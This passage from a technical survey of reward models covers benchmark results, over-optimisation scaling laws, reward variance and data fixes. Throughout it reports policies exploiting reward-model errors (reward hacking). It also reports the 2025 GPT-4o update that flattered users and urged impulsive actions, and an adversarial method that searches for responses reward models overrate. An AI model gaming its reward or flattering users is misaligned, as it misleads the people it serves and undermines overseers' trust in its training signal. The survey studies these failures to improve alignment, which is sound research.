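| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In 2024, the best reward model scored slightly below chance on the Hard split, with only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The best later model reaches 93.5%, so reward models can avoid strong style bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet, whose own reweighting of training pairs raised Hard accuracy but lowered Easy accuracy, give the size of the Skywork V2 training set as 26 million curated pairs.

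Curation can't be the whole explanation, because the V2 models share a training pipeline and still differ greatly. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds less than 2 points on Easy but 15 points on Hard. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base with a Llama base of the same size adds another 16 points on Hard.

The Hard score is misleading on its own. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest Hard score among the 20 best models of 2024, but it scored lower on Easy than on Hard, which suggests that it favoured plain responses whether or not they were right. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes one way this can happen. Some reward models penalise verbosity, and the penalty can outweigh a longer response's real advantage in quality.

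RM-Bench also varies style only by length and Markdown formatting. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed a reward model that strongly preferred code alone to code with an explanation, a bias that the benchmark's splits would not reveal.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six subjects, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

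Part of this fall comes from the change of format from pairs to four-way choices. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.0% on the first version and 76.5% on the second. A reward model that misranks 5% of pairs can fail at most 15% of four-way choices, because each failure requires misranking at least one of three pairs. The change of format alone could therefore lower its score to no lower than 85%. At least about 8.5 of the 18.5 points it lost must have another cause, such as harder or less familiar cases.

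The sixth subject, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.8 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. Scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.0 for the same answers meet only the first, and a policy trained on them would learn to answer "red" every time.

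Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". It still led when *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined it for remaining biases. *Skill-RM* (2026), which has a general language model follow written evaluation procedures, reports 85.0%, so the best score has risen by less than a point. On RM-Bench, the same method scored 91.5%, slightly below the Skywork model's 92.8%.

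Malik and colleagues also measured how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in use. They had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests. The average accuracy of the chosen responses correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for predicting performance at best-of-n selection, although the wide range of quality among the 113 models makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

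Benchmark scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models using PPO. Low-scoring reward models produced poorer policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy because they came from a different line of base models. Performance also fell when a reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO.

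Even so, this is an improvement on the first RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, a higher score on that benchmark was associated with worse policies after training.

### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the form of the original RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes are mechanical, such as putting quotation marks around the text or a space before each punctuation mark. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. A third group is specific to code, mathematics or safety.

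In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore score 100% on these pairs from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. That is still well above the 50% expected by chance, so the model had considerable ability to judge mathematics, but less than its original score suggested.

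Accuracy fell for all ten reward models tested, large and small, and under some changes it dropped well below chance. The scoring-layer model that was best on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Some of the changes are more adversarial than others. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the incorrect code, and a reviewer might reasonably object to such misleading comments. For a reward model they trained themselves, Wu and colleagues report results on paraphrasing, the mildest kind of change, separately from results on the other changes.

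| Type of prompt | Accuracy on original pairs | Average loss from paraphrasing | Average loss from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

The losses from paraphrasing are similar to those that LeVine and colleagues and Razin and colleagues found after translating or rewording responses.

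*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same changes to test reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues' results predate the Skywork V2 models, which have greatly raised scores on other benchmarks, but a newer audit tested two of the V2 models with reworded prompts.

### Preferences that depend on the request

That audit is *RMGAP*, the benchmark of stylistic preferences. It has 1,097 tasks, each with four responses that have clearly different profiles. A profile sets formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure each to one of five levels. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four.

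In a task about defining armed robbery, a reward model compares two responses, one terse and highly formal, the other long and casual. It should rank the formal response first when the prompt comes from someone preparing legal documents, and the casual one first when the prompt comes from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

Of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest on pairs, at 69.97%, where chance is 50%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank the responses, scored highest on picking the right response out of four, at 49.27%, where chance is 25%. Skywork's model was close behind on that task, at 49.16%.

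A reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly at chance on this benchmark. It would rank the formal response above the casual one for both people, and so be right for one and wrong for the other. At a score of 69.97%, the share of response pairs that the model reorders correctly when the request changes is about 40 percentage points larger than the share it reorders wrongly. If it never reordered a pair wrongly, it would keep the same order for the other 60%. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that much of a reward model's score can depend on the response alone.

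Each prompt also had two paraphrases. Skywork's model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time. Random rankings would match about 0.2% of the time. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their rankings depend on a prompt's wording.

Results for the same reward models on three benchmarks show how little a score on one says about another.

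| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | RewardBench 2 | *RMGAP*, pairs | *RMGAP*, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 73.1% | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 73.9% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 84.1% | 68.0% | 46.6% |

The last model beats URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B by more than 33 points on the Hard split but by less than 1 point on *RMGAP*'s pairs. Training may have reduced the biases that developers already measured and left others unchanged. But *RMGAP* also tests a different skill. A model that has learned to disregard style, as RM-Bench requires, might do worse when the user's request is about style.

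The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for implicit reward models. On RM-Bench, implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher than explicit models trained on the same four preference collections. On RMGAP, an explicit model based on Tulu 3 scored 62.7% on pairs, while its implicit counterpart, trained with DPO, scored 55.4%.

*RMGAP*'s labels may not match the responses that real users making these requests would choose. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks, while people inspected a random 20% of the tasks.

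### Robots that appear to make progress

A reward model for a robot takes an instruction and a video of the robot's behaviour, and scores each moment of the video. In the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) audited three such models using videos from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at everyday tasks. They measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

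Accuracy was 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

Separate examples show rewards rising while the robot fails. In one, the robot is told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three reward models keep increasing the reward. In another, a robot spills some nuts outside a plate while pouring them, and two of the three models keep increasing the reward.

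Tian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failures in the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers usually discard the ones they have. One of the three models, ReWind, learned to give a reward of t/T at step t of a successful demonstration with T steps. Progress on the task increases with time in those videos, so the model can't learn from them to tell the two apart. ReWind was also trained on artificial failures made by altering successful videos, but these don't look much like a real robot dropping something. In the terms used for language models, the data has poor coverage of cases where a robot seems to finish a task but doesn't.

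To test the explanation, the researchers gave information about failures to GVL, a method that prompts GPT-5 to score videos. Written descriptions of common failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of those videos improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

This is only indirect evidence for the explanation. GVL was given the failures in its prompt and was not retrained. Those failures came from evaluations of the same tasks, so they also contained information about what the evaluators cared about. Nobody retrained ReWind or the third model, Dopamine, with real failures. Harder tasks may also produce attempts that are closer in quality, which would lower accuracy whatever the training data contained. Tian and colleagues also consider whether the reward models lack necessary information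 about touch and force, but argue that people can judge the behaviour correctly without it.

### What a score can reflect

Disputed labels are one possible cause of a low score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement between labellers of only about 63% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. At that rate, no reward model can match a randomly chosen labeller on more than about 75.5% of pairs, because when two labellers disagree, its ranking can match only one of them. Le and colleagues' reward model, trained and tested on the helpfulness part of that collection, reached 72.64%, so it may have had little room to improve.

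Wang, He and colleagues also examined HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. Ratings differed by at least 2 points on helpfulness for 43% of responses, and on correctness for 42%. In another dataset, MultiPref, labellers preferred opposite responses overall in 46% of pairs, but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87%. Disagreement between labellers therefore explains low scores better on some subjects than on others. It is a poor explanation for low scores on RM-Bench's mathematics and code, where a program checked the answers.

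A reward model may also lack the ability to judge a response, even when the material is familiar. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from many combinations of base model and preference data. In mathematics, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is good at mathematics, beat those built on Llama models ten times the size, and neither source of preference data had a clear advantage. The choice of data did matter for factual accuracy and safety.

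To tell whether a reward model fails because the test cases are unfamiliar or because it lacks the skill to judge them, auditors would need to train the same base model on similar cases and see how much it improved, as Clymer and colleagues did with their elicitation measure. Auditors can rarely do this, because a benchmark provides test cases without a matching training set.

A high score may not mean that a reward model generalises well, because its training data may resemble the test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for outside developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the first version. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public collections such as AlpacaEval and MATH, which leaves it open to the same problem. RewardBench 2's new prompts avoid this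 at first, but developers can tune to them once they are public.

Several leading reward models share training data. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was trained on a relabelled version of the 80,000 pairs used for an earlier Skywork model, so when both models do well on a benchmark, the second result adds little independent evidence.

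## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

When developers optimise a policy against a reward model, the reward model's own scores help determine which responses it scores. The harder developers select for high scores, the less the selected responses resemble the reward model's training data, and the more likely the reward model is to overrate them.

### Best-of-n with a rare mistake

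Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Kind of response | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 0 | 3 |

The reward model scores 99.9% of responses correctly. If we draw two responses of different kinds at random, it ranks them correctly 98.9% of the time.

In best-of-n selection, an overrated response wins if any of the n candidates is overrated, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An ordinary response wins only if all n are ordinary, which has probability 0.899ⁿ. Otherwise, a good response wins.

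| n | Winner is good | Winner is overrated | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 80.2% | 1.6% | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 2.06 | 1.87 |
| 256 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 2.23 | 1.55 |
| 1,024 | 35.9% | 64.1% | 2.64 | 0.72 |

True quality peaks at about 1.91 with 38 candidates. With 1,024 candidates, the winner is on average worse than a response picked at random, although its score is more than twice as high. The reward model's accuracy on random pairs is still 98.9%.

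Best-of-n can only choose responses that the original policy might have written, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may often write responses that the original would almost never produce. This is why the theorem on regret needed a coverage factor.

### Rewards learned from early behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed what can happen when a reward model stops learning while the policy continues to improve. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using preferences between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they used only those from the beginning.

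The resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The preference labels in this experiment came from the game's own score, so labelling mistakes can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour had changed since the comparisons were collected. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably showed the agent losing many points and winning few.

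A large and varied set of comparisons doesn't always prevent this. Tien and colleagues used 52,326 comparisons to learn rewards for simulated robot tasks. They produced attempts of varying quality by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, and labelled pairs of these attempts using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

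| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

To check whether reinforcement learning had caused the failures, the researchers used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward scored higher in all three tasks, even though it performed worse. In the feeding task, it scored 277 against the other policy's 124, but its true reward was −27 against 129. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in raising the learned reward, and the failures came from errors in that reward.

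In the feeding task, the reward model used the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth instead of the absolute distance. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres. A sensible reward would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward, −d, has the same values while the spoon is in front but keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth. When the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the sensible reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10. Most attempts in the training data approached from the front, so few comparisons could distinguish the two rewards. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even beyond it.

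Tien and colleagues call reliance on such a shortcut causal confusion. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, partly because the learned reward increased with the speed of one of the arm's joints. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs improved the policy a lot but held-out accuracy only slightly. Across their experiments, held-out accuracy was not strongly related to how well the policy performed.

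### Too few examples of very good responses

The same problem appeared in an early chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the responses with the other. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the score from the model used in training rose above the other.

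This divergence shows that the policy had learned to exploit mistakes specific to one reward model. The test can't detect mistakes that both models share, so it probably understates the problem. The researchers used reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were more robust.

Bai and colleagues believe that the reward models became unreliable at high scores because the training data contained too few high-scoring responses. To collect the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two responses, so after the first turn the conversations contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The comparisons gave the reward model information about what to avoid, but little about how to rank good replies. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any sensitive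 question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Very good responses are also harder to rank, even when they are familiar. A later reward model was trained on data from three sources. It scored 74% on the original comparisons, 70% on comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-n, and 67% on comparisons of responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to better responses being harder to tell apart.

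### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

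They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the new distribution of responses is from the original policy's. For best-of-n, the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 for n = 1, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d)

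where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α measures the early benefit of optimisation and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the largest gain would be 1.25, at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. Halving β would double both the largest gain and the value of d at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

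Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same data did not improve gold reward, while using four times as much new data improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

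Random error alone would not produce the decline in true quality that these curves show. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average. Optimisation brings half the gain that the scores suggest, but true quality still rises with the score.

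Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect that most of the decline in response quality under heavy optimisation comes from responses outside the training distribution. They give the example of a reward model that keeps scoring longer answers higher even where extra length no longer improves them. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately, but it fits their best-of-n setup well. Although the training pairs and candidates all came from the original policy, a response that scores high enough to win among 60,000 candidates would rarely appear in the training data.

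One of their results favours held-out testing, though they call the evidence weak. Reward models with the same held-out loss seemed about equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. But the reward models shared an architecture and a data source, so the result does not show that held-out loss can be used to compare reward models with different biases.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on length than larger ones. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it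 worse.

### Measurements with current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's largest average gain in gold reward at any n.

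This peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, approximately in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. The √(log M) formula still fitted well when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

They derived the formula from a simplified model in which each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so the largest possible gain, in standard deviations, is

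√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Optimising well beyond K = log(pM) therefore risks exploiting errors in the reward model without much prospect of further improvement.

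The experiments support this practical advice better than they support the explanation. In the simplified model, comparisons provide no information about responses outside the training pairs. But the experiments tested the reward models on new prompts and responses, where they could improve only by generalising.

When developers compare different kinds of reward model, the one that gives higher scores can also select worse responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n test with two-billion-parameter Gemma models and up to 405 candidates. Of the three reward models compared, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but the gold model scored those responses lower than the ones the other two chose.

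Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that held-out accuracy can be a poor guide even when the reward models are closely related. They trained generative reward models, which write their verdict as text instead of giving a score. Some wrote their reasoning first and others answered immediately. The reward models learned from pairs of human-written stories, which a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes had labelled. The reward models then supplied the preferences for training policies to write stories.

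The reasoning models were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies optimised against the models that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In five of the eight, the difference was larger than the estimated uncertainty.

In one run, a policy was trained against a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its Elo rating from the gold model rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A gap of 302 Elo points means that the gold model would rate the earlier policy's story higher about 85% of the time. A policy trained against the same language model before any reward training ended higher, at 542, although that model was only about 60% accurate on held-out pairs. A reasoning model from partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later version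 with 82.3%.

The gold model may have been biased towards the reward models that resembled it, since it also answered without reasoning and came from the same Qwen3 family. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks, it chose the policy trained without a reasoning judge in 42, close to an even split. A high gold rating also did not guarantee variety, as 94% of the stories from one of the better-rated policies began with the same line. The decline from 803 to 501 is still a clear case of over-optimisation by the gold model's standard, but the comparison between the two kinds of reward model is less certain.

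### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy poorly. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good response and a bad one. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the responses correctly, but reinforcement learning adjusts each response's probability according to how far its score is from the average. With the second reward model, each score is only 0.01 from the average, so the policy barely changes at each step.

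Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this using reward variance, the variance of the scores across the responses a policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variances in the example are 0.25 and 0.0001, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer for the second reward model. Scores on responses that a policy rarely produces hardly affect the variance, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another.

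To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, serving as the true reward. They varied how many of each reward model's training pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. They also tested a version of the true reward with smaller differences between scores but the same rankings.

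| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| None from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to including a perfectly accurate reward model that was designed to improve the policy slowly. A measure that combined variance with accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

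The compressed reward generalises well, since it ranks every response correctly, familiar or not. It would be ideal for best-of-n selection, where only the order matters. Its weakness is that the policy improves slowly, which further training would help. A reward model that generalises badly can instead move the policy quickly in the wrong direction, and further training would then do more harm.

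In the same experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback failed to generalise. It was the most accurate of the trained models on UltraFeedback responses but the least accurate on the policy's own. Reward models with this pattern were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation. This one also had the lowest reward variance of the trained models, so a reward model can be inaccurate on the policy's responses and also improve the policy slowly.

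### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a change to the rewards may have contributed.

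Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

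Most of this points to a badly chosen reward signal rather than poor generalisation. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings would have failed to generalise if it had predicted approval for new responses that users then disliked. But when OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, they seemed to like it. The signal may therefore have predicted their immediate reactions correctly, while those reactions were a poor measure of what was good for them. In that case, more data of the same kind would not have helped. OpenAI's description of the primary signal also suggests that its existing rewards could detect sycophancy but had too little weight.

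The case more clearly supports a related point, that tests can miss a change in behaviour they do not cover, much as a held-out test can miss a reward model's errors on new responses. OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because results from users were favourable.

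Poor generalisation may still have contributed. Training could have pushed GPT-4o towards forms of flattery that were rare in the earlier feedback, and a reward model might have overrated them. OpenAI has not published the reward models' scores or their accuracy on the new responses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from such errors and how much from rewarding what users preferred.

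## Which changes to data and training improve transfer

A change to data or training can test an explanation for poor transfer, provided the comparison changes little else. For example, if a reward model scores long answers too highly because length predicts the label in its training pairs, removing that correlation should reduce the bias. If it scores unfamiliar responses inaccurately because training damaged what the language model had already learned, preserving that learning should make those scores more accurate.

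### Making cues uninformative

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to make surface cues useless without listing them in advance. They separate what depends on the prompt from what depends only on the responses, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. For each prompt, they borrow the two responses from each of two other randomly chosen pairs, which gives 14 new comparisons:

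- In eight, an on-topic response beats an off-topic one.
- In six, two off-topic responses tie.

For example, if the prompt asks how to descale a kettle, even the rejected kettle answer now beats a long, neatly formatted answer about tax returns. Two answers about tax returns tie, regardless of length.

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, it wins half the time on average, because winners and losers from each prompt are compared with winners and losers from other prompts. Across all nine comparisons with a winner, the longer response wins only 53%.

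The extra comparisons raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15% for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B that reads both responses together instead of scoring each separately. Most of the added comparisons with a winner have large gaps in quality, because an off-topic response is much worse than an on-topic one. The result suggests that easy pairs can improve transfer when surface cues don't reveal which response is better.

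Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that training on the extended data entirely removes the influence of cues such as length. But a reward model could satisfy all 14 added comparisons and still rank on-topic responses by length alone, for example by giving every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 plus its length in hundreds of words. The labels also treat every on-topic response as acceptable, so dangerous instructions that answer the prompt would rank above a harmless answer to another question.

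Ties between on-topic responses would close this loophole. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe a proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model, ties between equally good responses reduce reliance on a cue if the responses differ only in that cue. In the quality-and-length example, a tie between two responses of equal quality whose lengths differ by 3 would pull the length weight b towards zero without affecting the quality weight a. Such ties are hard to find automatically for cues that nobody has identified.

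### Searching for overrated responses

Another approach is to find responses that a reward model overrates and add them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to find them, using two reward models. The policy's reward is

score from the target reward model − λ × score from a second reward model

as long as the target scores the response above the average for that prompt. The constant λ is usually greater than 1, so the policy gains most from responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

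In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and the two smaller reward models differed only in the order of their training data. The researchers generated four attacks on each of 128 prompts and kept the most promising. On test prompts, all of these attacks met a strict standard for success, which required the attacked reward model to score the response above average while the true score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Over-optimising a policy against the same reward model produced such failures only 1.3% of the time.

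The method also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, with 27 to 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. People would spot these faults immediately, but ordinary preference data contains few examples of them.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each overrated response with an ordinary one, label the ordinary one as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training set. They then retrain the model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works. This supports the coverage explanation, since a small number of pairs from a neglected region fixed errors that the rest of the training data had not fixed. But it shows robustness only to this kind of attack, and a different search might find other errors.

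The method needs no new human labels, although each round requires reinforcement learning and a new reward model. The labels depend on the second reward model being right. If it wrongly gives a low score to an unusual but good response, the method will train the target to do the same.

In the same synthetic test, attacks based on RRM's pairs never succeeded, so the target reward model could evidently already detect responses to other prompts. If RRM's pairs help such a model, it is probably by making cues uninformative rather than by training it to recognise relevance.

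Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses also adds examples of its mistakes, but only as often as the policy makes them. In the experiment by Razin, Wang and colleagues on reward variance, replacing UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses made the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses but less accurate on UltraFeedback. Adding new pairs while keeping the originals should reduce this loss of accuracy on UltraFeedback, but it requires more labelling.

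### Reweighting existing pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to reduce style bias without adding training pairs. They started with a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference and sampled many slightly different settings of its weights that still fitted the data well. Across these settings, they measured how the loss on each pair varied with the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. If settings with a low loss on a pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight in training should improve Hard accuracy. The estimated effect is called the pair's susceptibility.

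The researchers then set a target of worse performance on Easy and better performance on Hard, calculated the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce it, and retrained the model. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs whose weights came out negative, which reversed 5.3% of the 74,508 labels. A more detailed version set separate targets for 15 combinations of subject and split, and reversed 18.1%.

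| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Three targets, with some refusal pairs restored | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

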